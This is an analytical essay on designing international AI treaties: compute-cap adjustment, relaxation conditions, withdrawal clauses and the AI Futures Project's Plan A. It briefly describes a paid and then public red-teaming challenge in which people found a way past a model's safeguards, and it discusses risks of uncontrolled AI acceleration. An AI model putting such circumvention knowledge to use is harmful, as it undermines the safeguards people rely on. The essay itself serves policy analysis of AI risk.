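The length of the delays depends on which event counts as the surprise. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly exposed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Counting from then, the parties took almost 28 years to list the chemicals.

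Faster procedures would have removed only part of these delays. In the Novichok case, the parties took about 21 months to agree on the change and six to bring it into force. The shipping rules took 15 months to write and adopt, then another 19 to take effect.

### Agreements that expire on purpose

States can also let an agreement end and negotiate a new one. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) modelled states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more useful it is to set a limited term and plan to renegotiate. Variation in results unrelated to the agreement ("noise") makes this less useful because states find it harder to tell what they have learned.

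Consider a hypothetical ten-year agreement from which two states together gain 10 units a year, when each could get 3 a year without it. They expect to gain 5 each, but soon discover that one is getting 8 and the other only 2. If they cannot renegotiate, the state getting 2 does better by leaving. If they have agreed to reset the shares to 5 each after three years, that state loses 3 units by staying for the first three years but gains 14 over the next seven, compared with leaving, so it has a reason to accept the smaller share until the reset.

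In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow quickly. The producers could accept the first quotas because they could renegotiate them later. They changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos counts the cartel's end as a sign that it had done its job, but prices roughly halved after the quotas collapsed in 1989, so coffee growers might disagree.

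Koremenos also studied a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn from UN records on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problems the states had faced, and another recorded the clauses in their agreements. In 60% of cases, states had been highly uncertain about how the agreement would work out. Most of the agreements had a fixed term, including more than 80% of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Her earlier statistical analysis, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term when they were more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less likely when a fixed term was burdensome.

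Fixed terms may also make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations lasted twice as long for agreements without a fixed term. This may be because negotiators have less to fight over when the result will not bind them for long, but states may also choose fixed terms for easier subjects.

These studies are better evidence of what states choose than of what works, because they do not compare how well fixed-term and permanent agreements solved similar problems. States could also correct a bad coffee quota at the next negotiation, whereas a badly set AI limit might allow irreversible harm.

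### Adjusting an AI agreement

An AI treaty could let a technical body propose new compute thresholds and let the parties approve them by a vote like the ozone treaty's. If the parties met once a year and changes took effect after six months, a threshold could be up to 18 months out of date. In 18 months, the cap would loosen by a factor of about 5 if training efficiency grew threefold a year, or about 15 if it grew sixfold a year. The emergency procedure in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would be faster, but lasting changes would still need American and Chinese approval.

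Tacit acceptance could help. The technical body could publish a lower threshold every six months, and it would take effect unless a set share of the parties objected. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to object openly instead of delaying a vote. But this would not force a leading AI power to accept a limit it strongly opposed.

*Scheduled reviews* are easier to agree on, but their usefulness depends on the decisions they produce. The parties to the NPT hold a review conference every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 conference removed all mention of AI from the draft but still could not agree.

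Triggers set in advance could save time by settling part of the argument before a crisis. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches but allowed 16 inches if any party to the older Washington treaty had not accepted the lower limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the higher limit applied without another negotiation. The trigger worked because everyone could see whether Japan had signed.

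Shlomit Wagman's 2026 proposal for triggers that slow AI development would require much harder judgments. Besides the warning signs that depend on AI research and tests, Wagman's triggers include unusual increases in chip use, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Inspectors might be able to measure chip use, but governments could argue for months about whether progress was "rapid".

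The trigger would also have to allow for the time governments need to respond. If the relevant capability doubled every 3.6 months and a pause took six months to organise, the capability would more than triple in the meantime. Negotiators would therefore need to set the trigger at less than a third of the dangerous level. At that point the danger might still look remote, and governments would be tempted to ignore it.

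Shaw and colleagues want restraint to begin even earlier. They use "anticipatory arms control" to mean limiting a technology before armed forces adopt it or it becomes difficult to restrict. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 people from governments, universities, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help anticipate risks.

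Such meetings can go ahead without every government's agreement, and they can put weapons experts in touch with developers before a model's release. But nobody has to follow the principles, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were already convinced that AI would affect global security. The next conference is due in April 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between the two meetings.

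### The costs of flexibility

Vague rules can postpone a dispute without settling it. A company planning a data centre needs to know what it may train there, and the term "dangerous AI" gives it little guidance. General wording with specific, adjustable lists would be clearer, but someone has to keep the lists up to date.

That work creates a risk of *capture*, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the regulator. The ozone panels relied heavily on industry engineers, who knew which substitutes would work, and some of their employers could profit from selling those substitutes. AI companies have less to gain from a strict limit, and they hold much of the evidence a technical body would need. Shaw and colleagues also note that few people are qualified for such work and that competition for them is intense. A body that depended on the companies for staff and data might raise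 its thresholds whenever new products exceeded them, much as the US government did with its export limits on computers.

States may also object to losing sovereignty. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when AI is safe enough to loosen the limits, and points out that governments might weigh unemployment or catastrophe differently from the council, which could discourage them from joining. Giving the experts narrower technical questions would reduce the problem. National courts may resist too. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not enforceable US law because Congress had not adopted them.

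Finally, states and companies may take a limit less seriously if they expect to renegotiate it soon. A developer that thinks the cap will rise next year has a reason to build the data centre now and lobby for the change. The ozone treaties reduced this problem by allowing quick adjustments only to the cuts for listed chemicals, while larger changes needed ratification. This is harder to copy for AI, because raising a compute cap far enough would effectively end the agreement. Negotiators could limit each adjustment to a factor of ten, which would still have been enough to offset the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain in efficiency.

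## When should an AI agreement be relaxed or ended?

Nobody has yet written a convincing test for when governments could safely loosen limits on AI. Past treaties are little help, because none of those Finke surveyed states how the parties would know it had achieved its purpose, and most only explain how a state may leave. Proposals for AI range from a five-year term to a halt that could last decades, and all of them must account for states that want to leave early. An easy exit attracts governments that doubt the danger, but it also lets them withdraw when a breakthrough makes leaving most tempting.

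### Four tests for a relaxation condition

A *relaxation condition*, in Finke's terms, is one that loosens a limit once the parties have met it. Under a compute cap, that means raising the number. Finke proposes four tests for such a condition:

- *Accuracy*: the parties can meet it only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies aim at its wording or opponents of AI try to block it.
- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the parties have met it, from evidence they all trust.
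- *Sovereignty*: a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of the risk changes.
- *Precedent*: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke assumes that the governments involved fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and therefore ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are Finke's ratings:

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
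|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

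The low accuracy rating for a fixed term is easy to accept, because a calendar date contains no information about risk and developers who expect the limits to lapse can stockpile chips in advance. The precedent rating for having no condition is less clear, because Finke rates it low in the discussion but medium in the table. The UN Charter, which has no termination clause, supports the medium rating.

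The ratings for an absence of incidents look too generous. Under a cap, people would keep using existing models, so a few years without incidents would mainly show that those models were manageable. Finke admits that this is weak evidence about stronger models, and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Verifying the condition would also be harder than its "high" rating suggests. One database that Finke cites counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Governments could argue over whether to blame the AI or its user in any of these incidents. After the Hugging Face breach in 2026, people disagreed about whether it was a loss of control or poor cybersecurity.

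*Preparedness* covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke rates it high for accuracy but calls measuring it an open problem, so the rating applies to a measure that does not yet exist. Candidate measures include a vote by a council of experts, mathematical proofs that a system cannot produce harmful output, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

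Another possible condition for relaxing an agreement is that a model's safeguards withstand a test against attackers, but a model can pass such a test and still be vulnerable. Researchers at Anthropic paid testers to look for a way to make a protected model give harmful answers to ten test questions. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had found a method that worked on all ten. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after 3,000 hours of failed attacks would have done so too soon, even though everyone could have verified that the parties had met the condition.

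### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke recommends deciding the conditions for relaxing the agreement later, which is the only option without a rating for accuracy. The limits would take effect at once, unlike the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. A new organisation would then have five years to propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

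This plan reflects how little anyone knows, and the years under limits would show how they affect safety research. But agreeing on how to decide is useful only if the parties do decide. The agreement ends by default after five years unless the parties act, so a government that wants it to end can reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions instead. That would help only if the subset excluded the government blocking them, which is unlikely if that government is American or Chinese.

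The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a better default. It required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period. The conference had no option to end the treaty, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent. An AI treaty could copy this default, though states with doubts would be less willing to sign.

Algorithmic progress would also make the cap less strict while the organisation deliberated, by a factor of 243 over five years if training efficiency tripled each year. The parties might need to lower the cap first, but Finke's scheme mostly covers when to raise it.

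### Where the four months come from

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that some state outside the agreement could still become a serious competitor. The notice period follows from a race between that outsider and a party that wants to respond:

1. The cap is roughly the amount of compute that one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run.
2. An outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run of that size and starts building a data centre.
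3. A party to the agreement sees this and gives notice.
4. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four.
5. With four months' notice, the party is free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider can start training.

The third step has to happen on the first day of construction. If the party notices construction two months late, the outsider can train for two months before the party is allowed to respond. Finke also warns that construction could get faster, especially if the cap falls to a level that needs only a small site. This is already a problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft on which Finke models the cap. The draft's limit is so far below the frontier that a few hundred chips could reach it within weeks, and an outsider could rent those chips without building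 anything.

A competitor outside the agreement may be a less urgent threat than Finke assumes. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up with the United States and China, and much of that time would pass before a single training run mattered. Outsiders can still weaken a deal between two powers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal among the main obstacles to prolonging New START, the last American–Russian nuclear treaty.

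The calculation's larger omission is how much warning the other parties need if one leaves for its own advantage. It covers only how soon a threatened party needs to get out. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States made a breakthrough and gave four months' notice, China would have less time to prepare than it would need to close even the existing gap.

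Four months would be fairly short by the standards of other treaties. In the data that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, collected on 86 agreements, it falls at the 28th percentile, so about 24 agreements had a notice period that short or shorter and about 62 had a longer one. Arms treaties tend to allow quick exits too:

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | Who has used the clause |
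|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending no earlier than December 1936 | No | Japan |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | Yes | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | Yes | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | No | United States, twice |
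| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Yes | Nobody |

Finke's appendix lists the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but the treaty requires three. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. That treaty only partly supports this, because it kept its members in for about fourteen years but then let any one of them end it for everybody without giving a reason.

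### "Extraordinary events" and North Korea

Under the NPT and several later arms treaties, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other parties, and sometimes to the UN Security Council, but nobody has to approve the explanation.

North Korea gave notice under the NPT in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed that it only had to wait the one day left from its 1993 notice. Many parties rejected this, and the United States still treats North Korea as a member in breach. At the parties' next meeting, the chairman kept North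 Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to decide whether it was still a member. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The dispute over its legal status did little to stop the programme, but that status does affect what other states can demand. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains that a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect. Withdrawing states must also act in good faith and give reasonable notice, and there is a legal presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. So a party to an AI agreement could not normally reject the limits on training and keep the access to chips it had received in return.

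Drafters can make a dishonest exit even harder. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state fighting a war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep a state bound while inspectors investigate it for cheating. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, and an AI treaty could keep data centres built under its terms open to inspection for some years after withdrawal. Neither rule would physically stop a determined government, but breaking one would give other members a clear reason to respond.

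### Could a breakthrough release a party?

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. Article 54 lets a party leave at any time if all the others consent. Without that consent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the departing party must give a year's notice.

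Article 62 lets a party rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A party cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty, so a government whose scientists made a breakthrough in forbidden research could not use this rule to get out of the treaty.

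International judges have applied the rule strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to advances in environmental knowledge, among other changes. The court did not think these advances had been completely unforeseen, and it noted that the treaty included articles that allowed for new knowledge.

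An AI breakthrough would be even harder to call unforeseen, since governments would be signing because they expected AI to become more powerful. A state would struggle to argue that it had not expected superintelligence so soon, or had not foreseen an algorithm that made it possible on a few hundred chips. Published forecasts of superintelligence range from next year to the next century, and researchers have warned for years that it might need little computing power. The treaty's own procedures for changing its thresholds would also weaken the state's argument, as similar articles did in Hungary's case.

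The requirement about obligations is another obstacle. In a 1973 fisheries case between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice said that a change must make performance essentially different from what the party had undertaken. A breakthrough would greatly increase what a state gave up by staying under the cap, but its duty not to train above a certain size would be the same.

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But Article 62 seems unlikely to apply under Finke's own treaty, because the treaty would contain a withdrawal clause designed for this event. The clause would be good evidence that the parties had foreseen it.

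Lawyers could still disagree, and probably no court would decide. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of the rules as customary law, and neither it nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. Each government would judge its own case, and the others would decide how to react. Drafters should therefore specify in the treaty whether a breakthrough releases a party from its obligations.

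### How easy should it be to leave?

A right to withdraw can encourage states to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes it as insurance against the departure of other members or a change in outside conditions. A long notice period also protects members by preventing others from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage, but each state wants the others bound by it while keeping a short notice period for itself.

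Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubtful state and its partners each gain 1 unit from an agreement if no breakthrough occurs. If one occurs, the doubtful state wants to leave, and loses 1 unit for each month of notice it must give. Its partners have held back their own research, so they lose 6 units if it leaves without notice, and 1 unit less for each month of notice. At a 20% chance of a breakthrough, the doubtful state expects to gain 0.8 units and lose 0.2 for each month of notice, so it will accept a notice period of up to four months.

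| Chance of a breakthrough | Longest notice the doubtful state accepts | Shortest notice its partners accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | None needed |
| 20% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 40% | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

In this example, no notice period satisfies both sides if both put the chance of rapid progress above 25%. If one side puts it at 40% and the other at 10%, they can still find a period that suits them both. A shared expectation of rapid progress is therefore a bigger problem than disagreement, and a treaty that gives states a simple right to leave is easiest to negotiate when at least one side expects not to use that right.

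The example also assumes that a state starts preparing on the day it gives notice. A real government could choose its chips, staff and algorithms before giving notice. It could also skip the notice, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. The four months of warning might then shrink to a few weeks, or to none.

Drafters could make it easier to leave for some reasons than for others. A state might be allowed to leave quickly if inspectors confirmed that an outsider had passed the cap, but have to wait a year if the breakthrough was its own. This would protect cautious states without rewarding the one that was ahead. It would work only if the parties could tell whose breakthrough it was, which is another fact a government would have reason to hide.

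### A halt until it is safe

MIRI's draft has no planned end date. Its researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Finke quotes three of the draft's conditions for ending the halt: an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI "with due caution". A public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 called for a similar prohibition, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

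These conditions have the right goal, but experts may never reach the consensus they require. Eight weeks of debate in 2023 hardly changed the views of either the sceptics or the experts who were worried. Nobody could test the methods on a superintelligence before the halt ended, so experts would have to agree about a system that did not exist. A council that required near-unanimity could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed, while one that needed only a majority would lead to disputes over its membership.

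Finke points out that the joint project could become more powerful than any single member, which would make governments reluctant to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part before the halt could end, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

### Plan A's race against its own decay

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" assumes that a deal between the United States and China would not last. In the plan, the two countries sign in 2029 and then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal, according to the AI Futures Project.

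In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Arms agreements tend to collapse. The American–Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years. Each side might also have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, and the project calculates that a secret programme could use them to reach a decisive lead in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous models. A longer wait would also prolong the risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might help prevent.

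The date is a target, though, and the plan requires researchers to solve alignment before going further. If they have not, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons for hurrying, because if the deal is likely to collapse after a decade or two, the parties may not be able to extend the pause when they need to.

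Plan A aims to deter countries from leaving the agreement early. Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. A country that broke the deal would then lose most of the computing power it had gained under it.

The threat has to be credible, because the plan lets computing power grow during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an uncontrolled acceleration would be if the deal broke down. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes such an acceleration about five times as fast. After a breakdown in 2033, it would therefore run 25 times as fast as before the deal,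 so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. After a breakdown in 2040, it would run about 600 times as fast, and the same process could take less than a day.

Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres. An attacker would expect to lose its own, and by the 2030s most of both economies might depend on them. The cheating country might already have copied its best model elsewhere. A few days of hesitation could be fatal, and new leaders might not share the fears of those who signed. These objections are persuasive, and they mean that the temptation to leave the agreement would grow every year while the penalty became harder to impose.

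Another critic objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. One of the authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus the mutual threat would still be better than the present race. That may be true, but a government would probably want to know how it could win a dispute before putting its economy within a rival's reach.

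Reliable lie detection could make the deal more stable, but only if it arrived before the deal broke down. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes its prediction that the technology will make cheating much harder, since officials who refuse a test will need an excuse. The authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5–20%.

Forethought would instead start by freezing the construction of chips and data centres while letting software improve slowly. A secret project could steal software more easily than hardware, and models that improve through new methods may be harder to understand than models that are simply larger. But governments could add data centres later if this approach proved too risky, whereas few would agree to demolish those they had already built.
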